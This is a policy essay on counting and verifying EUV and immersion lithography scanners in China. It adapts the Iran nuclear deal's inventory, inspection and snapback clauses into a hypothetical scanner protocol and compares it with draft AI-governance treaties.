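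By watching these tools, inspectors could estimate the maximum number of scanners China could make. Suppose an institute has four measuring stations for EUV mirrors, and each mirror occupies a station for two months. The institute could finish at most 24 mirrors a year, enough for four scanners with six mirrors each. A fifth new scanner would mean some mirrors had come from elsewhere.

The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how complete the list of tools was. Iran did not have to declare flow-forming machines that its missile industry used, and optics has the same problem on a larger scale. The Changchun institute also works on telescopes and satellite cameras, so the polishing and coating machines that could make scanner mirrors may be in halls that China considers military. The measuring references would be the best items to list, since each fits one mirror shape, but they are small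 and a skilled optics workshop can make new ones.

Inspectors would also need the right to visit places that China had not declared. The prototype would be even harder to remove within the Iran deal's 24 days than an ASML scanner, but inspectors would first have to find the right building. According to Reuters, recruits in Shenzhen worked under false names with matching identity cards, and Huawei kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. An inspector who interviewed one of these engineers might learn nothing about the rest of the machine.

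Outsiders eventually learned of both projects. The public found out about the EUV prototype several months after it was completed, because people with knowledge of it talked to journalists. Aishengna, which has 7 billion yuan of registered capital and no website, was founded in August 2023, and Reuters was the first to name it as the maker, almost three years later. Foreign intelligence services may have known much sooner, but these are long delays for an agreement under which a couple of dozen scanners could matter.

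### Do export controls speed up Chinese production?

A common objection to export controls is that they create the competitor they are meant to prevent, and that foreign sellers cannot count the scanners this competitor makes. ASML's finance chief made a version of this argument against the MATCH Act. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) reports that the Act was part of the Senate's defence bill by late November 2026, and estimates that about 350 advanced machines would lose ASML's servicing.

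Stopping exports could plausibly help Chinese scanner makers improve their machines. A new scanner improves only when a chipmaker runs wafers on it and tells the maker what went wrong. Chinese chipmakers long refused to do this. AI Futures Project quotes an executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that none of them had "dared to activate such a machine". An ASML machine gives better yields and more wafers, so a company that can get one has no commercial reason to help a domestic rival. If exports stop, it has to work with the domestic maker. Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools have won many more orders at home since the controls began.

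The dates fit as well. China began recruiting foreign-trained chip engineers aggressively in 2019, the year the Netherlands blocked the EUV sale. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and then turned to domestic equipment. Yuliangsheng and Aishengna both appeared within the next three years.

Defenders of the controls answer that China wanted its own scanners long before anyone refused to sell it one. It founded SMEE for that purpose in 2002, renewed the effort in 2008 after SMEE had fallen well short, and named EUV as a goal in 2015. They can also cite three people who told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and held back Huawei's production of advanced chips. The controls also cover etching, deposition and measuring tools, without which a new scanner is hard to test on advanced chips. According to @lithos_graphein, people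 in Washington see the prospect of Chinese scanners as a reason to hurry, since the controls will lose their force once those machines work.

The controls seem to have made China try harder and given its toolmakers customers they could not win before, while denying China the machines and parts that would have helped it most. Without the controls, China would almost certainly have EUV scanners by now, and engineers in Shenzhen could have studied a complete one. China had state programmes before the controls, which weakens the claim that the controls caused its effort, but those programmes achieved little, and the faster progress came after 2019.

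A smaller fleet is not always easier to count, though, because more of it may come from Aishengna instead of ASML. On present plans, Chinese-built machines would still make up less than a tenth of the advanced immersion scanners in China at the end of 2027, so most of the fleet would have records abroad. The Chinese-built share will rise each year that domestic production grows and imports do not.

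## What would a scanner protocol modelled on the Iran deal contain, and who would accept it?

A lasting count of the scanners in China would need terms that China accepts. Researchers have drafted several AI agreements that deal with chipmaking equipment. Most cover who may buy a scanner in more detail than how to keep count of those already in factories.

### Existing proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. Article VI covers lithography, etching, deposition, measuring, testing and packaging tools for AI chips. Members could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but each sale of equipment would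 need consensus in an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. According to notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, the rule for equipment is stricter because AI chips last only a few years, while a country that joined, built up its factories and then left could go on making chips for many years afterwards.

For AI chips, the MIRI draft comes close to the Iran deal's inventory. Members would register all sizeable clusters of chips within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. Article VI requires monitoring of "key inputs to chip production". The commentary gives EUV machines as an example, but the article creates no register of scanners and leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

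In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that tracking EUV machines and other critical components could probably prevent secret chip production for years. They suggest registering important production sites, inspecting factories and auditing their inventories. They also want shared export controls, but warn that these are hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

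*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards a scanner register. Its list of regulated items includes EUV machines, Zeiss optics, Cymer lasers, masks and photoresists. Suppliers would put barcodes or radio tags on parts and keep tamper-resistant records of transfers, and inspectors would visit both suppliers and chip factories. A company whose inventory did not match the records could lose access to regulated components. The list does not name immersion scanners, but it would cover many of them indirectly because they contain Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers.

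The outline closest to the Iran deal is in an appendix to Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification. He calls the outline hypothetical and "not a policy suggestion". Under it, suppliers and chip factories would report their stocks of cutting-edge chipmaking machines, and inspectors could look for undeclared ones. The most centralised suppliers might also have cameras and continuous monitoring at their gates.

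Other proposals treat scanners more briefly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on EUV machines alongside inspections and verified shutdowns of chip factories. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that countries could detect each other's new factories by monitoring the supply of lithography equipment.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. By their count, only two control exports of chipmaking equipment (the MIRI draft and Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan), and three include factory inspections. The comparison has no category for a register of machines. They argue that this gap is not pressing because secret factories cannot yet make frontier AI chips, but that tracking equipment would become more useful if dangerous AI needed fewer or simpler chips.

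The Iran deal seems to have had little influence on these designs. Scher and colleagues mention it when they discuss sanctions, but for monitoring they turn to American-Soviet missile treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and ordinary IAEA safeguards. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the chemical weapons treaty, the Wassenaar export-control arrangement and the American Covid vaccine programme.

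### The Iran clauses, rewritten for scanners

The protocol below is hypothetical, and none of the proposals above contains it. It adapts the Iran deal's clauses for an agreement covering EUV and immersion scanners.

| Iran clause | Scanner version | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial inventory (80.1) | Maker and owner separately list every scanner and its main modules within 120 days | Yes |
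| Numbering (80.1) | Separate numbers for the frame and each main module | Yes |
| Reports of changes (80.1) | 30 days' notice of sales, moves and upgrades | Needs deadlines and a speed test |
| Confirmation of failure (30) | Inspectors attend the scrapping, and modules stay listed until someone destroys them | Needs changing |
| Sealed storage (29, 70) | Seals and a power meter on idle machines | Yes |
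| Monitored production tools (80.2) | Monitoring at optics makers' gates, and a list of tools that could make scanner optics | Needs changing |
| Approval of new designs (43) | Notice of each prototype | Fails as written |
| Access to suspect sites (74–78) | Watch on the exits within 24 hours, entry within 14 days | Needs changing |
| Fixed duration | Register lasts as long as the machines, with regular reviews of any cap | Fails as written |

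The first inventory could be more reliable than Iran's because it would draw on two lists instead of one. The maker and the owner of an imported scanner could each send inspectors a list before seeing the other's, and inspectors would investigate any machine that was on only one. This check would be weaker for a Chinese scanner in a Chinese factory, because one government would oversee both lists.

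A label alone is not enough to number a machine, since someone could move a barcode or radio tag from one machine to another. For projection optics, the maker's measurements of tiny errors in the polished mirrors could serve as a fingerprint, because two mirrors are unlikely to have exactly the same errors. Inspectors could check the fingerprint only when the optics were out of the scanner, so they would normally read the number plates and use the fingerprint in cases of doubt.

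The Iran text set no deadline for reporting changes to the inventory. A scanner protocol could require thirty days' notice, which would be a small burden on owners because moving a scanner already takes a lot of planning. Inspectors would also need a way to measure upgrades. EEAS's text required Iran and its partners to agree on a procedure for measuring the performance of three centrifuge models. The scanner equivalent would be to time each machine as it exposes a standard batch of wafers. The Iran deal's rule that a replacement centrifuge had to be of the same type would matter for scanners too. If an owner replaced ten 160-wafer-an-hour EUV scanners with ten 220-wafer-an-hour machines, the count would stay the same, but the country would gain the capacity of almost four older scanners.

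The Iran deal didn't say what should happen to a broken rotor, but the MIRI draft includes rules for scrapping AI chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. A general ban on salvage would waste usable scanner parts, because ASML reuses most of the parts it takes back. Scrapping a scanner should therefore remove only its frame from the register, and a surviving lens or light source should keep its own entry.

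To avoid the loophole in Iran's list of production tools, a scanner protocol should include any tool that could make or measure a listed part. A machine that coats telescope mirrors would count if it could also coat a scanner's mirrors. Inspectors might not have to enter the workshops. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch the gates of certain former missile plants for 13 years, where they could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A crate of mirrors would fit in far more vehicles than a missile would, but Zeiss needs to ship only about 50 sets of EUV optics a year for new machines, so inspectors could match each set to an order.

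Iran could design new centrifuges on a computer, but for ten years it needed the Joint Commission's approval before it could build a prototype for mechanical testing. Under the same rule, ASML would need foreign governments' permission to develop its next model, and China would have to submit its Shenzhen machine for approval. The MIRI draft is stricter because Article VIII restricts research that advances AI chip fabrication. Scanner makers would fight either rule. A requirement to report each prototype and register its optics would be easier to accept and would still keep the count accurate.

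The MIRI draft would give inspectors access to a suspect site within 24 hours, much faster than the Iran deal, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus. China could therefore block an inspection in Shenzhen, and the United States could block one in Arizona. Iran had no such veto in the Joint Commission. A scanner protocol could instead follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

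For a whole scanner, entry within 24 hours is faster than necessary. Stopping someone from driving away with the mirrors is more urgent, and the draft helps by letting officials watch the site and search departing people and vehicles while they wait to enter. A scanner protocol could keep that immediate watch and allow 14 days to arrange entry. In that time, the factory could cover its screens and agree on a route for the inspectors. It could also propose another way to answer the inspectors' question, as Iran could under paragraph 77.

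Fixed terms suit scanners badly, because a scanner can run for more than 20 years. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* was to end after 10 years, and most of the annex's limits after 10 to 20. The parties could review a cap on scanners every five years or so, because chipmaking changes quickly, but the register should last as long as the machines on it. If it lapsed and the parties later wanted a new cap, they would have to find every machine again.

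### One scanner from factory to scrap

The table follows a hypothetical immersion scanner with five entries in the register: the frame, the lens, the laser and two wafer stages.

| Year | Event | Who reports it | What inspectors check | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Zeiss ships the lens to ASML | Zeiss and ASML | The crate at Zeiss's gate | 1 |
| 2029 | ASML installs the scanner in South Korea | ASML and the chipmaker | Five numbers and a speed test | 5 |
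| 2034 | An upgrade makes it 10% faster | ASML and the chipmaker | A new speed test | 5 |
| 2040 | The chipmaker sells it to a dealer | Chipmaker and dealer | The crates, which they seal | 5 |
| 2041 | A German factory buys it | Dealer and buyer | The seals, then the five numbers | 5 |
| 2049 | The owner scraps it but keeps the lens | The owner | Destruction of the other four items | 1 |

The lens is registered a year before the scanner is built and stays on the register after the scanner is gone. If the owner sells the lens as a spare in 2052, the buyer will have to state which frame it is for.

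The dealer's warehouse is the weakest point, because the scanner is in crates, prints nothing and sends no data. If the chipmaker reports that the crates have left but the dealer never reports their arrival, the register will show a machine overdue in transit, and inspectors can start asking questions within weeks. If the two companies conspire and report nothing, inspectors will find an empty space on their next visit to the South Korean factory, which could be up to a year later if visits are annual. A break in the scanner's data link to ASML could warn them sooner.

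A ten-year register that opened in 2028 would have closed two years before this sale.

### The bargain

Iran accepted these intrusive terms in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council tied the end of its earlier sanctions to an IAEA report confirming that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. The six powers did not have to open their own enrichment plants under the deal. A scanner agreement, by contrast, would have to put inspectors into private factories in several rich countries that are under no sanctions, as well as in China.

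| Party | Possible gains | Main fears |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A count of Chinese-built scanners | Inspectors in American factories, less freedom to tighten export controls |
| China | Parts, servicing and perhaps machines that it cannot buy now | Exposure of its EUV programme, a list of sites for others to sanction or attack |
| Netherlands, Germany, Japan | A way to answer accusations like the one in 2026, steadier trade with China | Foreign vetoes over exports, leaks of designs |
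| Taiwan, South Korea | Early warning if China exceeds a limit | Disclosure of their factories' capacity, and for Taiwan a dispute over its status |
| Chipmakers | Predictable rules for buying and servicing machines | Rivals learning their plans |

China is the party most like Iran, because it is the main target of the export controls and could gain from their relaxation. But Iran wanted to sell oil and use foreign banks, neither of which gave it more centrifuges. China most obviously wants more and better scanners from ASML, and those are what the agreement would limit. The other governments would hardly supply EUV machines in return for a cap on scanners.

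Servicing would be a better reward. ASML could maintain and supply parts for every immersion scanner that China had declared, and for no others, which would give China a reason to declare its machines. The visiting engineers would also keep reporting which machines were still there. The offer would do little to persuade China to declare scanners built in Shanghai or Shenzhen, which don't need ASML's engineers. For those, China would probably want something else, such as an end to the blacklisting of its chipmakers or a guaranteed supply of foreign AI chips for permitted uses.

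China would also have to consider what happened to the sites Iran declared. The workshop at Karaj, where inspectors had installed cameras, was attacked in 2021 and again in 2025. Foreign intelligence services may well have known about Karaj anyway, but a Chinese official could still see a register of optics institutes as a list of targets. The MIRI draft would reinforce that fear. It allows military strikes as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues want countries to gather AI chips in declared sites partly because such chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". A protocol that China might sign would probably have to ban attacks on registered sites, though this could not guarantee their safety.

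The American government already gets part of what it wants through export controls, without admitting inspectors. It has little reason to trade those controls for a register while it believes they keep China far behind. The case for a trade grows stronger as Chinese factories install more domestic machines, because export controls neither stop those machines from being installed nor provide a count of them. But by then the United States will have less to offer, since China will depend less on foreign parts and servicing.

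For the Dutch government, the main problem with the MIRI draft is that the Netherlands would have no seat on the first Executive Council, while China could veto ASML's sales to Taiwan. The draft does let the council add members. An agreed quota would be simpler because ASML could deliver any machine that kept the buyer's country under its cap, and the register would show the change.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar arrangement could cover scanners, but Taiwanese chipmakers would still object because they have far more commercial secrets to protect than a nuclear power station does.

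### Trade secrets

Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis, but these problems could determine whether a scanner agreement is possible. A full list of one company's scanners, with their models and speeds, would show rivals how much it could produce and where it was expanding. A visitor to the production line might also learn which layers the company prints with EUV and how quickly.

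To count a scanner, an inspector needs to see only a few number plates and sometimes a speed test on blank or standard wafers. The inspector does not need the customer's mask, the settings for a real product or the yield. Inspectors could visit during planned maintenance, when the machine is not printing anything secret. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors of large data centres could check only randomly chosen chips or racks. Scanner inspectors would have to see every machine, but they could keep each visit short.

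Secrets in the paperwork may be harder to protect than those on the factory floor. The Iran deal called for the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. The MIRI draft has confidentiality rules too, but it requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The same rule for scanners would send TSMC's equipment list to Beijing and SMIC's to Washington. The inspecting body could instead keep the full register and give governments only national totals and unresolved discrepancies. Both countries would then have to trust the inspectors more than the MIRI draft assumes they will.

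Iran also had some say over who the inspectors were. Under the deal, Iran would generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which in practice excluded Americans. Chipmakers might want to exclude inspectors from countries with a competing chip industry. Many nationalities would still be eligible but few experts would be, because the people who know scanners best have usually worked for a scanner maker or one of its customers. Barring inspectors from working for a competitor for several years after they leave the inspectorate might help, if the job paid well enough to compensate.

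Governments may refuse inspections. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence. Satellites can find a large new chip factory, but they cannot count the scanners inside.

### Is an international agreement the only way?

The case for an international agreement is that it could give inspectors access to China. ASML can list the machines it sold, and the Dutch government can check its export licences, but neither can inspect a laboratory in Shenzhen or number the optics made in Changchun. Spies might find some of the machines in China, but they could not produce a complete inventory. Inspectors can work there only with China's consent, which China is unlikely to give unless other countries accept inspection too.

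The argument is weaker for scanners from ASML, Nikon and Canon. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United States could keep a register of every machine and main module that their companies sell, and make servicing depend on a verified location. They would not need a treaty with China, but China could refuse the checks and do without the servicing.

Such a supplier register could prepare the way for a wider agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) similarly argues that governments can try out inspections and location checks on AI chips while enforcing export controls, then use whatever works in an agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to comply with future verification. A scanner's sales contract could require the buyer to report moves, keep the number plates readable and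 admit an inspector if an agreement comes into force. Adding these terms before a sale would be much easier than negotiating them with the owner ten years later.

Starting the register as a tool for enforcing American export controls may also make China less willing to accept it as neutral later. Moving it to an international body before China joined might help, if that body also inspected factories in the United States and allied countries.

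### What should happen when access ends

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback four and a half years after inspectors lost their regular view of Iran's centrifuge workshops. The penalty was all or nothing, which may help explain why they waited. A scanner protocol would need smaller penalties that start sooner.

Loss of access should itself trigger a response, because inspectors without it may never be able to prove that a machine is missing. Triggers could include a refused visit, a broken seal, withheld recordings, a module without a register entry, or a data link that sends nothing for more than three days without a good explanation. Most of these alarms would have innocent causes, such as a power cut at the factory or a seal that an engineer broke by accident.

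The MIRI draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. A scanner protocol could use those deadlines and then require access to the machine by day 14. If inspectors still hadn't seen it by day 21, suppliers would automatically stop delivering new scanners and upgrades to that country. An advanced wafer usually takes about three months to make, so if a scanner disappeared on day one, the first penalty would come about ten weeks before the scanner could have produced any finished chips.

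Suppliers should keep servicing the machines until later, perhaps day 60, because stopping would remove the engineers who can still see the rest of the fleet. Either step should begin without a vote, though a vote could cancel it. The text should also specify which procedures a government must complete before triggering them, because the dispute over whether the Europeans had followed the right ones left Iran's legal position unsettled.

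The protocol also has to cover the case in which the inspected country keeps its promises and the others do not. After the United States left the Iran deal and restored its sanctions, Iran exceeded the enrichment limits from July 2019 while still admitting inspectors, then cut back monitoring in February 2021. A scanner protocol could similarly let China suspend its cap on scanners if the suppliers withheld the promised servicing, but require it to keep the register open. The others would then see how many machines China added, which would make it easier to restore the cap later. China could still break this rule, but it would have a lawful way to retaliate without ending the count.

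A scanner protocol should send records abroad while relations are still good. The Iran deal provided for automated collection of measurements, but the data went only as far as IAEA offices at the nuclear sites. For scanners, the inspecting body could send encrypted copies of camera pictures and machine logs abroad every day. It could split the decryption key with a neutral government, and the two could combine their halves only after a trigger. Owners might accept this because no single foreign body could read the copies. A government that ended access could not take back the copies already sent.

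Makers should keep their sales, service and module records for as long as a machine might run. The inspecting body could also publish the total number of scanners in each country once a year, after a delay. Outside analysts had no equivalent figure for Iran's rotor tubes. A national total reveals much less about any one company than a list by factory, though in a country with a single large chipmaker it would reveal nearly as much.

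Under the MIRI draft, a country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving and use that time to remove its advanced chipmaking equipment or make it permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. A country with 100 EUV scanners would give up machines that cost about €24 billion at 2025 prices, and a government that wanted to leave in order to make more chips would almost certainly refuse.

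A final count during the notice period is a more realistic demand. At ten visits a week, inspectors could check 400 immersion scanners in 40 weeks, testing each machine's speed and recording which modules were in its frame. Iran gave only eight days' notice before it ended the monitoring of its centrifuge workshops, which would allow about a dozen visits.
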